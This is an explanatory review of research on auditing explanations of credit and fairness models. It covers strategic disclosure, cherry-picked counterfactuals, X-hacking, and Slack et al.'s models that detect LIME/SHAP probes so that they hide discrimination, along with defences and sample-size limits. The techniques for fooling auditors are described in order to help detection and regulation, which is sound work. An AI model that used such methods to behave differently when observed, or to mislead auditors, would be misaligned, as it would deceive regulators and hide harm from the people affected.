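Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, prove that a sender can test in private and still persuade a suspicious auditor. In their model the sender designs its tests in private, runs a number of them that the receiver doesn't know, and discloses whichever results it likes, but it cannot forge results. There is still an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as with full commitment, provided that it can always run at least one test and that the receiver has a "punishing" response that the sender never prefers to what it would get under commitment. For a developer that always wants approval, refusal is such a response.

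Suppose half of the developers can run one test and half can run two, and the auditor cannot tell which is which. The earlier, laxer test would now pass too many non-compliant models, because some developers get a second try. So the developers use a stricter test, which a non-compliant model passes 32 percent of the time on a single try, instead of 43 percent. With two tries, a non-compliant model passes 54 percent of the time, and the average over both groups is 3/7, or about 43 percent. Taken at face value, a pass means a 57 percent chance of compliance. The auditor lowers this to 50 percent to allow for second tries, and approves. The developers again get 60 approvals.

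This works in theory because the auditor knows how many tries developers tend to have and how strict their test is. The auditor also refuses any developer who submits a result from a different test. Real auditors know much less, and the theorem proves only that such an equilibrium exists, so developers may end up in a worse one.

The limit also depends on every developer being able to run a test. Suppose 10 percent of developers have no test to show. The auditor must refuse silent developers, because otherwise everyone with a bad result would stay silent. It therefore refuses three compliant models for lack of evidence. At most 27 compliant models can then get approval, along with 27 non-compliant ones, so the limit falls from 60 to 54.

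Dai and colleagues study a developer that publicly commits to one test but may run more in private afterwards. If the auditor knows how many extra tests the developer can run, the developer can prove that it is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and publishing them all. If the auditor is unsure of the number, the outcome depends on whether the developer could gain from further evidence after the first result. In a yes-or-no audit it could not, because a model that passes already has approval, and further evidence cannot undo proof that a failing model breaks the law.

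This changes if the auditor can also grant conditional approval. Suppose it does so when its estimate that a model is compliant is at least 1/3, and grants full approval at 2/3. Conditional approval is worth 2 to the developer and full approval is worth 3. The developers' best test now passes all 30 compliant models and 60 of the others, and the auditor grants all 90 conditional approval. But suppose half of the developers can privately run a perfect test afterwards. The 15 with compliant models publish the proof and get full approval. Only 15 of the remaining 75 models are compliant, so the auditor's estimate falls to 20 percent and it refuses them all. The developers could switch to another first test, but Dai and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives them what full commitment would.

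Arieli and Stewart's main theorem seems to contradict this, since the auditor can still use refusal as a punishment. But the two papers differ on how the auditor may react to unexpected evidence. In the main theorem, it may refuse a developer that produces an unexpected result, even one that proves compliance. Dai and colleagues require the auditor to accept proof of compliance. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, they need an extra condition, which the yes-or-no audit meets and the three-way audit does not. Requiring the auditor to accept proof is more realistic for regulators, which could hardly defend refusing a model they know to be lawful.

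In both papers the sender starts out ignorant. Ali and colleagues consider one that already knows its type and can prove it, as a developer might know its model's true reliance on race. They show that voluntary disclosure can come as close as one likes to any outcome that commitment to a test would give, under three assumptions:

- No sender strictly gains by revealing its exact type.
- Every possible statement is consistent with some worst type that no sender would want the receiver to take it for.
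- No single type is common, and a slight change in beliefs can settle a tie between the receiver's best decisions.

The assumption about exact types usually fails in audits, because a developer with a good model wants to prove that the model is good. In an example by Ali and colleagues, without that assumption every sender ends up revealing its type, even though senders would on average have preferred to reveal nothing.

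Developers have more room to be vague when the auditor makes a yes-or-no decision. In the earlier example, five developers have models that rely on race for 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of a decision. Suppose the auditor approves a model if it expects that figure to be 15 percent or less, and the first four developers all file the statement "no more than 30 percent". Their average is 15, so the auditor approves all four, and the developer at 0 gains nothing by being more precise. But if the auditor reads the statement as meaning 30, only the developers at 0 and 10 can win approval, by filing more precise statements. Both outcomes are consistent with rational behaviour, so an auditor can do better just by announcing that it will assume the worst about every vague statement.

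### How much choice developers really have

These models matter for explanations only if developers can get different charts for the same model. Bordt and colleagues tested this on standard datasets. They trained one model to predict people's incomes from 12 inputs and explained its decision about one person with four methods: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and a method that derives attributions from counterfactuals. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the credit, while the counterfactual method gave most to the ninth. In the German Credit data, which describe loan applicants by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

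A developer can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a medical dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) whose predictions agreed in 94 percent of cases. The SHAP charts could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. With the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision. These examples mostly involve one person or one pair of models, so they prove that developers have room to choose but don't measure how often that choice would change an audit.

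*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of six explanation methods on four benchmarks. The typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the inputs the same way and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. In *AGOP-IxG* (2026), researchers at the credit company Credit Karma compared methods on real income and credit-card data and found that none was clearly best. They note that people typically choose a method by convention. A lender could therefore defend almost any common method as normal practice.

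A developer may not even need a second method to get a different explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how explanations change when a modeller replaces exact ages with age bands. Rerunning LIME on the same model changed its ranking of the inputs more than the age bands did. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. A developer can therefore rerun LIME with a new random seed (the number that sets which altered copies the software draws) to get another explanation to choose from.

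*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) distinguishes providers that alter the model or data to get a better explanation from those that exploit only the explanation stage. In *X-Hacking* (2024), Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues studied a version of the first strategy, in which an analyst searches among equally accurate models for one with a convenient SHAP chart. For each of 23 datasets, they trained an ordinary model, noted its most important input, and then looked for a model at least as accurate whose top three inputs did not include it.

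When standard software trained models for an hour without regard to the charts, it produced no such model for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model qualified. A search that aimed at the chart from the start found one within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes for 14 of these. It took just over two minutes on a set of credit approvals and 55 minutes on the German Credit data.

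The search works when inputs overlap. If occupation carries much of the same information as sex, a model can use occupation instead and lose no accuracy. Sharma and colleagues note that nobody could shift the SHAP values this way if all inputs were independent. They found no cases of the practice in real use, though a careful analyst would leave few traces. The resulting chart can also be perfectly faithful, since the model the lender picks does put less weight on sex.

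### Choosing the yardstick afterwards

Counterfactuals offer a further trick, which Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate with a refused loan. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job who earns €25,000. Two of the explanations that the lender could give her are:

- She would have got the loan if she had earned €28,000 and been a man.
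- She would have got it if she had earned €26,000, had a permanent job and been 31.

A lender that promises the explanation with the fewest changes must give the one that mentions sex, which has two changes, while the other has three. But the lender could look at both explanations first and then say that it prefers the one with the smallest total distance, with every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The explanation without sex has the smaller distance, 1.025 compared with 1.044. Both criteria are standard. An auditor who repeats the calculation will get the lender's answer and cannot tell that the lender chose the criterion after seeing both explanations.

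Hinns and colleagues also simulated an auditor who had the full code. The developer had ten candidate counterfactuals for each person and secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When the developer claimed to pick the closest candidate, the auditor could catch the deception by checking the other nine. Detection was harder when the developer claimed to pick the candidate with the fewest changes, because many candidates tied. None of the first ten cases showed the deception, and only eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss it 43 percent of the time, and one who checked 50 would miss it less than 2 percent of the time.

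Larger samples help an auditor only when the developer has broken a criterion it stated. They don't help with the lender that chose its criterion after seeing the results, because its explanations really are the best by that criterion. General measures of quality don't help either. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor could easily conclude that the restricted explanations were better.

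### Is an explanation method like an experiment?

In persuasion theory, a test turns the truth about a model into a result, with known chances of error. An explanation method also turns a model into a result, and a developer benefits from a lax method for the same reason it benefits from a lax test. The developer can even make a method noisier on purpose, for example by running LIME with too few altered copies of the input to give a stable answer.

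The comparison is weakest in what the auditor knows. In the audit with 60 approvals, the auditor knew that non-compliant models pass 3/7 of the time, and its correct reasoning depended on that figure. An auditor has no such figure for a SHAP chart made with a given set of reference data. *AGOP-IxG* points out that real data contain no true attributions to measure a method against. An auditor could build models that discriminate and count how many get a short bar for race, but the count would apply to the developer's model only if that model were like the auditor's.

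Arieli and Stewart, like Dai and colleagues, also assume that test results for a given model are independent. The results of hidden attempts are probably related, because two versions of SHAP are likely to make many of the same models look better than they are. Ten attempts may therefore be worth only a few independent ones, and the figure of 89 percent would then be too high. But a developer with full access to its model doesn't have to try methods at random. If it can work out which reference data will shrink the bar for race, it may succeed almost every time.

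Finally, LIME and SHAP measure different things about a model, so comparing them isn't like taking someone's blood pressure twice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between methods is informative only if they measure the same quantity, use the same baseline and alter the inputs in the same way. Many reported disagreements don't meet these conditions. A flattering chart may therefore be an accurate measurement of something that has little to do with discrimination. An auditor can't fix that by averaging ten charts, because someone still has to decide which quantity is legally relevant.

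### Fixing the method in advance

In the audit of 100 models, fixing the method before anyone sees a result makes a large difference:

| Arrangement | Models approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer files the best of ten charts, auditor assumes one | 92 | 38 |
| Developer files the best of ten charts, auditor knows | 0 | 70 |
| Developer commits in advance to the laxest test that will work | 60 | 70 |
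| One method that flatters 20% of bad models, fixed in advance | 44 | 86 |

Commitment lets the auditor take a chart at face value, and it helps developers with compliant models, whom the auditor would otherwise refuse along with everyone else. But if the developer picks the method, the auditor makes no more correct decisions than it would by refusing every model. The improvement to 86 comes from the stricter method, which gives the regulator a reason to choose the method itself.

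The commitment must also cover everything that affects the chart. For counterfactuals, Hinns and colleagues list the model, the method, the random seeds, the criterion for ranking candidates and the rule for breaking ties. For SHAP, the list would include the reference data. If the commitment omits any of these, the developer can still choose it after seeing the results.

The timing of registration is harder to control than in medicine. Researchers can't know how a drug trial will turn out before they enrol patients, but a lender with a finished model can try every setting in private and then register the one it likes. The auditor can reduce this advantage by choosing the cases and random seeds after the lender has registered its method. The lender then can't pick a favourable seed or applicant, but it can still pick reference data that make the model look good on nearly every case. To prevent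 that, the lender would have to register its method before training the model, or the regulator would have to set the reference data.

Even with a registered explanation method, the lender can still choose among models. Because the method is fixed, the lender can use the kind of search that Sharma and colleagues ran to find a model that produces the explanation it wants. They suggest that registered plans would also have to cover the range of models and settings. Otherwise the lender can keep training until the registered method gives sex a short bar, even if the model now uses occupation as a substitute for sex.

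## Why can LIME and SHAP describe a model wrongly?

Even a regulator that runs LIME or SHAP itself can get a chart that describes the model wrongly, because both tools work by running the model on artificial cases. The chart therefore partly reflects the model's outputs for invented people.

### Applicants who could not exist

SHAP creates artificial cases when it fills in "unknown" inputs with values from other cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data where this can combine "never married" with "husband". Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, imagine a dataset of house sizes and prices. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP keeps the size and swaps in prices from the rest of the data. Many of those prices belong to small houses, so the model receives large houses at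 very low prices. LIME adds noise to each input separately, which also breaks the link between size and price.

Developers train models and test their accuracy on real cases. Neither step controls how a model treats an impossible case, such as a husband who has never married. Two models can therefore agree about every real loan applicant but disagree about impossible ones. Because LIME and SHAP can test models on impossible cases, they can explain these two models differently.

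### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose two models receive the same two yes/no inputs, which always match in real data. Half of all real cases are (0,0) and half are (1,1). One model returns the first input and ignores the second, and the other does the reverse. Both models decide every real case the same way.

For a person at (1,1), both models return 1, while the average prediction is 0.5, so SHAP has 0.5 to share out. The standard software draws each unknown input from the reference data without regard to the known ones. A correlation-aware version draws only values that occur together with the known ones. For the model that uses the first input, this gives:

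| Known inputs | Average prediction, independent replacement | Average prediction, correlation-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when the second input alone is known. Independent replacement then pairs a second input of 1 with a first input of 0 half the time, although no such person exists. The correlation-aware version infers that the first input must also be 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can become known gives these shares:

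| | Independent replacement | Correlation-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Model using the first input | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Model using the second input | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

With independent replacement, the split of credit between the inputs depends entirely on what the model returns for the impossible cases. If it returns $a$ for (1,0) and $b$ for (0,1), the first input's share is $(1+a-b)/4$ and the second's is $(1+b-a)/4$, even though nobody will ever receive either decision.

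LIME has the same difficulty. Its altered copies include (1,0) and (0,1), and with these it can give the first model a coefficient of 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. With only real cases, any two coefficients that add up to 1 would fit equally well. A method has to go beyond real cases to determine which of the two inputs the model uses, because real cases contain no information about this.

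Suppose the first input is sex and the second is the title on the application form, Mr or Ms. A model that uses only the title treats every man and woman exactly as a model using sex would, but SHAP with independent replacement gives sex a share of zero. It therefore hides discrimination through a substitute. The correlation-aware version gives sex the same share whether the model uses sex or the title, so it hides which one the model uses. That can matter legally, because an American lender relying on this version could give a refused applicant a reason that its model never used.

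Experts disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended independent replacement for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses correlation with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the alternative for risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on cases that never occur. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent, which is rare in data about people.

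The problem also arises on real data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained a model to predict from census records whether people earned more than $50,000. They then adjusted a copy to suppress its dependence on sex. The two models made the same prediction for 98.5 percent of the data. Standard SHAP gave sex a share of zero in the adjusted model, while a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between inputs explained both models similarly.

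Standard SHAP can also go wrong when nobody has adjusted anything. In another test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records with 20 inputs each. One percent were outliers, whose first five inputs broke a pattern that the other records followed. A model found every outlier, so a correct explanation would rank those five inputs highest. Standard SHAP failed to rank them highest for a quarter of outliers when the data contained little noise, and for two-thirds when the data contained the most. It failed because it mixed values from different records, which created new cases that looked like outliers. The correlation-aware version made far fewer errors.

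### Discriminatory models with innocent charts

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how far a developer could exploit this weakness. They used three datasets: German Credit; records on 1,994 American communities and their crime rates; and COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida and their risk scores for reoffending. Their models based real decisions mostly or entirely on race or, for German Credit, gender. Before the manipulation, LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race or gender first. Afterwards, LIME ranked something else first in all of the COMPAS cases held out for testing, and SHAP did so in 84 percent of them. In a second variant, SHAP did so in 67 percent.

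Because SHAP partly resisted the deception, hiding discrimination from it meant changing some of the model's decisions. Models built to deceive LIME reproduced the original discriminatory decisions in every held-out case. Those built to deceive SHAP did so in 91 percent of COMPAS cases, 80 percent of German Credit cases and 75 percent of cases in the crime data. A lender that discriminates for profit would therefore lose some of that profit by hiding the discrimination from SHAP.

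A regulator would gain little by choosing its own settings. The manipulation worked equally well over a wide range of width settings for LIME, and with 5, 10 or 15 groups of reference cases for SHAP. Changing the method helped more, since models built to fool LIME didn't mislead SHAP. But models built to fool SHAP misled LIME to varying degrees, so a second method is a useful but not dependable check.

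Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe "fairwashing" as building a substitute model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. SHAP depends on the cases used as reference data, and *The Unseen Hand* (2026) lists biased sampling among the known ways to distort it.

### Making the artificial cases more realistic

The most direct fix is to give the model artificial cases that resemble real ones. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the usual sampling in LIME and SHAP with data generators, programs that learn how inputs are related and produce new records. For example, a good generator gives a large house a high price.

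They tested three generators on the same datasets as Slack and colleagues, and gave the deceptive models access to the generators too, as a well-informed developer would. They counted how often each method ranked the sensitive input first, since the models' real decisions depended only on that input.

Two of the generators made LIME much harder to mislead on COMPAS and German Credit. The third made LIME easier to mislead, which Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute to badly chosen settings. SHAP improved most with a generator built from decision trees, but was still easier to mislead than the improved LIME. The researchers suggest this is because SHAP replaces only some of a person's values, and the new values, even if they come from a realistic record, may not fit the ones it keeps.

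The repair helped LIME much less on the crime data. This dataset has 100 inputs, many of which are shares of the same population, such as the percentages in different ethnic groups, which must add up to 100%. The generators probably failed to learn such strict rules, while a deceptive model could learn them. Credit files contain similar rules, since the loan's size, term and interest rate determine the monthly payment.

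Better sampling also changes explanations of honest models. The new SHAP values were almost the same as the old ones, but LIME's differed considerably. A regulator that switched to the improved LIME could not easily compare new filings with old ones.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that IME, an older method for estimating Shapley values, was fairly hard to mislead even with its original sampling. They want the law to give inspectors access to sensitive models' training data so that inspectors can build good generators. They also argue that a repair need not work every time, because a few cases in which race ranks as the most important feature would be enough to arouse suspicion. This is reasonable if the regulator then investigates, but a regulator that looks only at average attributions could miss those cases.

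### Comparing answers on artificial and real cases

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) keeps the artificial cases but checks whether the model's answers to them are plausible. The auditor collects real cases and records the model's decisions on them. For any further case, the software finds the 15 most similar real ones and measures how well the model's answer fits its decisions on those, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detection score is roughly the average fit on real cases minus the average fit on artificial ones. A high score suggests that the model behaves differently when someone is explaining it.

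They compared models that discriminated openly with models that concealed it:

| Data | LIME, open | LIME, concealed | SHAP, open | SHAP, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime data | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 caught every concealed model without a false alarm, but for LIME the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's artificial cases are so unusual that even an open model's answers to them fit badly with its answers to real cases. Carmichael and Scheirer could find the narrow range because they knew which models were deceptive, whereas an auditor with a new dataset would have to guess it.

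The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because it comes from only three open models, each of which followed a simple rule based on one input. A real credit model with hundreds of inputs may behave strangely on artificial cases because it was not trained on anything like them, even if its developer had no intent to deceive. An auditor would need to try the test on many ordinary models before using it to accuse a lender.

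Carmichael and Scheirer also use the measure to correct explanations. Their software throws out artificial cases with implausible answers and draws new ones until it has enough. In most tests this brought race or gender back to the top of the ranking. In one LIME test on the crime data, race returned only to second place, although the detection score still exposed the deception. The method needs realistic cases, which can be expensive to collect, and Carmichael and Scheirer did not test models that cheat only occasionally.

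### Taking correlations into account

Correlation-aware SHAP is a more fundamental fix because it uses only cases that can occur. Two models that agree on all of those cases must get the same explanation, so a developer can't alter the explanation by changing what a model does with impossible cases.

The drawback of correlation-aware SHAP values is that they describe the data as well as the model. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs and measured how much accuracy each input added. The results agreed with the correlation-aware SHAP values of the original model. For an accurate model, these values therefore largely show which inputs help predict the outcome. If sex helps predict loan default, it may receive a sizeable SHAP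 value in an accurate credit model that uses only income and employment.

Calculating the values is also difficult because it requires estimating the average prediction for people who share certain characteristics, and the data may contain few such people. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, discuss what happens if the software simply averages over exact matches. If an applicant's every value is unique in the data, whichever input becomes known first identifies the applicant, and the estimate jumps to the applicant's own score. Each input comes first equally often, so all inputs get an equal share of the difference between that score and the average prediction. If the score is 20 points below average and there are ten inputs, each gets −2, including any that the model ignores.

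Better estimates need a second model that predicts the first model's average output from incomplete information. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tried TabPFN, a network that was trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets and can handle a new table without further training. On highly correlated measurements of shellfish, the error score was 9.1 when the inputs were treated as independent and 1.1 with TabPFN. An earlier method was almost as accurate but took about 12 hours, while TabPFN took four minutes, though the two ran on different hardware.

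On census data with 14 inputs, the same approach took about three days to explain predictions for 162 people, or 11 hours with a slightly less accurate setting. The calculation covered all 16,384 combinations of known and unknown inputs, and each further input doubles that number. A regulator could sample the combinations to save time, but this would add error. Olsen and Christensen tested accuracy and speed, but not whether a developer could manipulate the results.

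Yeh and colleagues argue that manipulation remains possible even with perfect estimates. The guarantee covers models that agree on every case that can occur, but a developer may be able to change the explanation by changing what the model does in very rare cases, a change that few accuracy tests would reveal. Yeh and colleagues propose a version of SHAP that weights each prediction by how common the case is. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this explains the weighted predictions and not the model itself. They give an example in which the model depends on only one input, yet that input gets a share of zero.

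Taufiq and colleagues suggest a compromise called ManifoldShap. It replaces unknown inputs independently, as standard SHAP does, but discards any combination outside a region of realistic cases. In the example with two matching inputs, a region containing only (0,0) and (1,1) gives shares of 0.25 each. If the region also contains the two impossible cases, the shares return to 0.5 and 0. Whoever chooses the region therefore decides how closely the result resembles either version.

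In one test, Taufiq and colleagues used two strongly correlated inputs and a model that depended only on the first. They then changed the model's behaviour on rare cases and looked at how often each method ranked the wrong input first:

| Method | Original model | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SHAP | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Correlation-aware SHAP ranked the wrong input first in more than 30 percent of cases, even for the original model. ManifoldShap was slightly less accurate than standard SHAP for the original model but much more accurate for the altered one.

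They also repeated the experiments of Slack and colleagues on COMPAS and the crime data, with irrelevant inputs that were correlated with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant input first. Standard and correlation-aware SHAP both ranked an irrelevant input first more often than race. But this test favoured ManifoldShap, because the region it treated as realistic was the same one in which the models discriminated. A real auditor would have to guess the boundary of the region in which a developer's model discriminates, and ManifoldShap does not protect against changes to the model inside the region the auditor chooses.

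### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) combine the two methods by multiplying each input's LIME coefficient by its SHAP value. They noticed that as deceptive models get better at telling artificial cases from real ones, SHAP starts to fail early but worsens gradually, while LIME starts to fail later and does so abruptly. On COMPAS, the product started to fail about as late as LIME and then worsened gradually, like SHAP.

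Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is incomplete. They used deceptive models designed to fool LIME or SHAP, and nobody had designed one to fool the combination. They also didn't test whether SHLIME explains ordinary models well.

Multiplying a LIME coefficient by a SHAP value gives a number with no clear meaning, because the two measure different things. For the loan applicant whose income had a LIME coefficient of 2.9 and a SHAP value of −12, the product is about −35. Multiplication also removes an input from the explanation if either method scores it zero. In one of Slack and colleagues' COMPAS examples, the manipulation changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0, so the product would be zero however large a share SHAP gave to race.

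### Evidence that a developer can forge

Unraveling requires evidence that a developer can withhold but not forge, and these findings show that developers can forge explanations. If every developer in the earlier audit of 100 models can produce a flattering chart, an auditor who sees one will still estimate a 30 percent chance that the model complies.

Repeating the SHAP calculation doesn't solve this problem, because the numbers are correct. A mathematical proof that the developer had computed SHAP properly would only confirm them. The developer falsely presents those numbers as an explanation of the decisions that real people receive.

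A LIME or SHAP chart that makes a model look bad is still useful, because no developer has a reason to fake one. If race ranks as the most important feature, the cause could be the model's odd behaviour on the artificial cases these methods generate, but the regulator has good grounds to investigate.

Most of the repairs also need realistic data, whether to train a generator, find similar real cases, estimate correlations or draw the region for ManifoldShap. A developer that supplies the data can influence the repaired explanation by choosing which records to hand over. The repairs therefore make forgery harder mainly when the auditor can get records elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau, or can require the developer to hand over its complete files.

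## Can an auditor check explanations against decisions?

An auditor can check an explanation without knowing how the developer produced it. If a lender says it refused someone for a certain reason, the auditor can check whether the lender's other decisions fit that reason. For this to work, the explanation must imply something about other people, and the auditor must be able to find enough of them.

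### The bouncer's excuse

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a model that people can only query from outside with a club bouncer. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them another reason, such as their white shoes. A person given that reason can confirm that they are wearing white shoes, but can't tell whether the bouncer turns away everyone who wears them.

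A lender can automate such excuses. It decides with its discriminatory model, then builds a second model for each applicant that doesn't use sex or ethnicity but gives the same decision, and explains the second model. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that half of all possible yes-or-no models using only lawful inputs would work, because the second model only has to match the real one's decision on a single applicant. If the real model is a decision tree, their procedure removes every question about a forbidden input and keeps the branch that this applicant followed.

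Testing a single decision and its explanation can't expose the trick, because an honest lender could have sent the same answer. But excuses given to different people can conflict. In one example, the club tells a 62-year-old that it refused him because he was in disguise, yet it admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair because they match on every lawful input but get different decisions. A model has at least one incoherent pair if and only if it uses a forbidden input.

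To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four inputs as forbidden. They took 50 real applicants and replaced each one's values for those four inputs with those of the other 49, one applicant at a time.

| Values swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, by their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
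| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Foreign status | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 |

(These estimates look cautious. If each pair is an independent draw, about 107 pairs are enough for all four inputs and 1,700 for sex and marital status.)

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that the check is hard. That is true for a refused applicant, because the lender can block them after a few queries, but a regulator with the right to query the model could easily send a few thousand pairs. The test also misses substitutes, which is a more serious limitation. If a model uses occupation in place of sex, and occupation counts as a lawful input, there are no incoherent pairs to find.

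### Explanations that say where they apply

The bouncer's excuse could be contradicted because it implied a general rule. A SHAP chart that gives income −12 points implies nothing as definite about other applicants. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose two checks. The first, consistency, is that cases with the same explanation should get the same decision. The second, sufficiency, is that if the explanation given for one case also fits another, both cases should get the same decision. For example, if a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, it should label every photograph with a zebra "savannah".

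SHAP always passes the consistency check, while LIME sometimes fails it. But SHAP passes only because its shares add up to the difference between the score and the average, so people with identical shares must have identical scores. A lender could invent the shares and still pass, as long as the shares added up to the right total. The check also requires many people to receive the same explanation, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that verification is impossible otherwise.

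Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, don't require identical explanations. They define an explanation of the decision about a person $x$ as a region $R_x$ that contains the person, together with a simple rule $g_x$ for everyone in it. A lender might say that it refuses applicants who earn less than €30,000 and owe more than €15,000. The region is everyone with such finances, and the rule is "refuse". The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

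$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the real model and $x'$ is a random person from the population. If 200 applicants fall in the region and the lender approved 30 of them, the local loss is 15 percent. The auditor sets a tolerance, say 10 percent, and estimates what share of all applicants received explanations that exceed it.

A lender could get a local loss of zero by drawing each region around one applicant, but each explanation would then apply only to that applicant and explain nothing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure the share of the population that each region covers, and call the smallest share the locality, $\lambda$.

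In this setting, the auditor receives a random sample of people, with the model's decision and the developer's explanation for each. The auditor can't choose the cases or look inside the model. A consumer group that collects letters from refused applicants is in roughly the same position, except that its letters aren't a random sample.

### Why small regions need so much data

To test a rule, the auditor needs people to whom it applies. If the true local loss is 10 percent, the auditor needs about 140 people in the region to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. If the region covers 5 percent of applicants, a random sample must contain about 2,800 people. If it covers 0.1 percent, the sample must contain about 140,000. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the region's share of the population.

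Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this holds for the audit as a whole. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the auditor needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

records, where $\gamma$ is the tolerance, $\epsilon_1$ is the relative margin of error around it, and $\epsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations. The method splits the sample in two, takes explanations from one half and tests them on people from the other half who fall in their regions.

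A cleverer auditor might hope to manage with less by combining weak evidence from thousands of regions, each containing only one or two people from the sample. The lower bound rules this out. If the auditor has no more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

records, where $\epsilon$ is the larger of the two margins and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, then for any auditing method there is a model with explanations that it misjudges at least a third of the time. The proof constructs models for which a handful of people in a region reveals nothing at all about the quality of its rule. The power of $\lambda$ is slightly below one because chance puts several people into some regions early, much as a group of 23 has an even chance of containing a shared birthday.

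The lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular lender's explanations may be easier to check. Its constants are also small, so it proves only that sample sizes well below $1/\lambda$ are inadequate. Upper bounds in this field can overstate how many samples are needed. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) guarantees its method for computing explanations with about $10^{11}$ samples on a standard income dataset, although about 1,000 were enough in practice. But a developer computing an explanation can generate as many artificial cases as it likes, while this auditor has to wait for real people to fall in the region.

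### Three spheres and a short table

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use an artificial population to show how small the regions can get. A third of the people lie on each of three nested spheres with almost the same radius. The model approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. An explanation consists of a ball around one person and a flat boundary that divides approvals from refusals inside the ball, roughly as in LIME.

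In a small ball the spheres look almost flat, so a rule with a flat boundary can separate them. In a larger ball they curve away from the boundary and the rule makes mistakes. For any person on the outer sphere, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This limit shrinks quickly as dimensions are added because a patch a third as wide covers a third of a line and a ninth of a surface, and each further dimension divides its share by three again.

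| Dimensions | Largest share an accurate explanation can cover | Sample needed for 140 people in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 420 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 2.8 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 163 billion |

With 20 dimensions, the auditor would need about 20 times as many people as are alive.

The German Credit data also have 20 inputs, but that doesn't put them in the last row, because inputs in real credit files overlap and many take only a few values. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations of image classifiers are this local, but they didn't measure locality on credit data.

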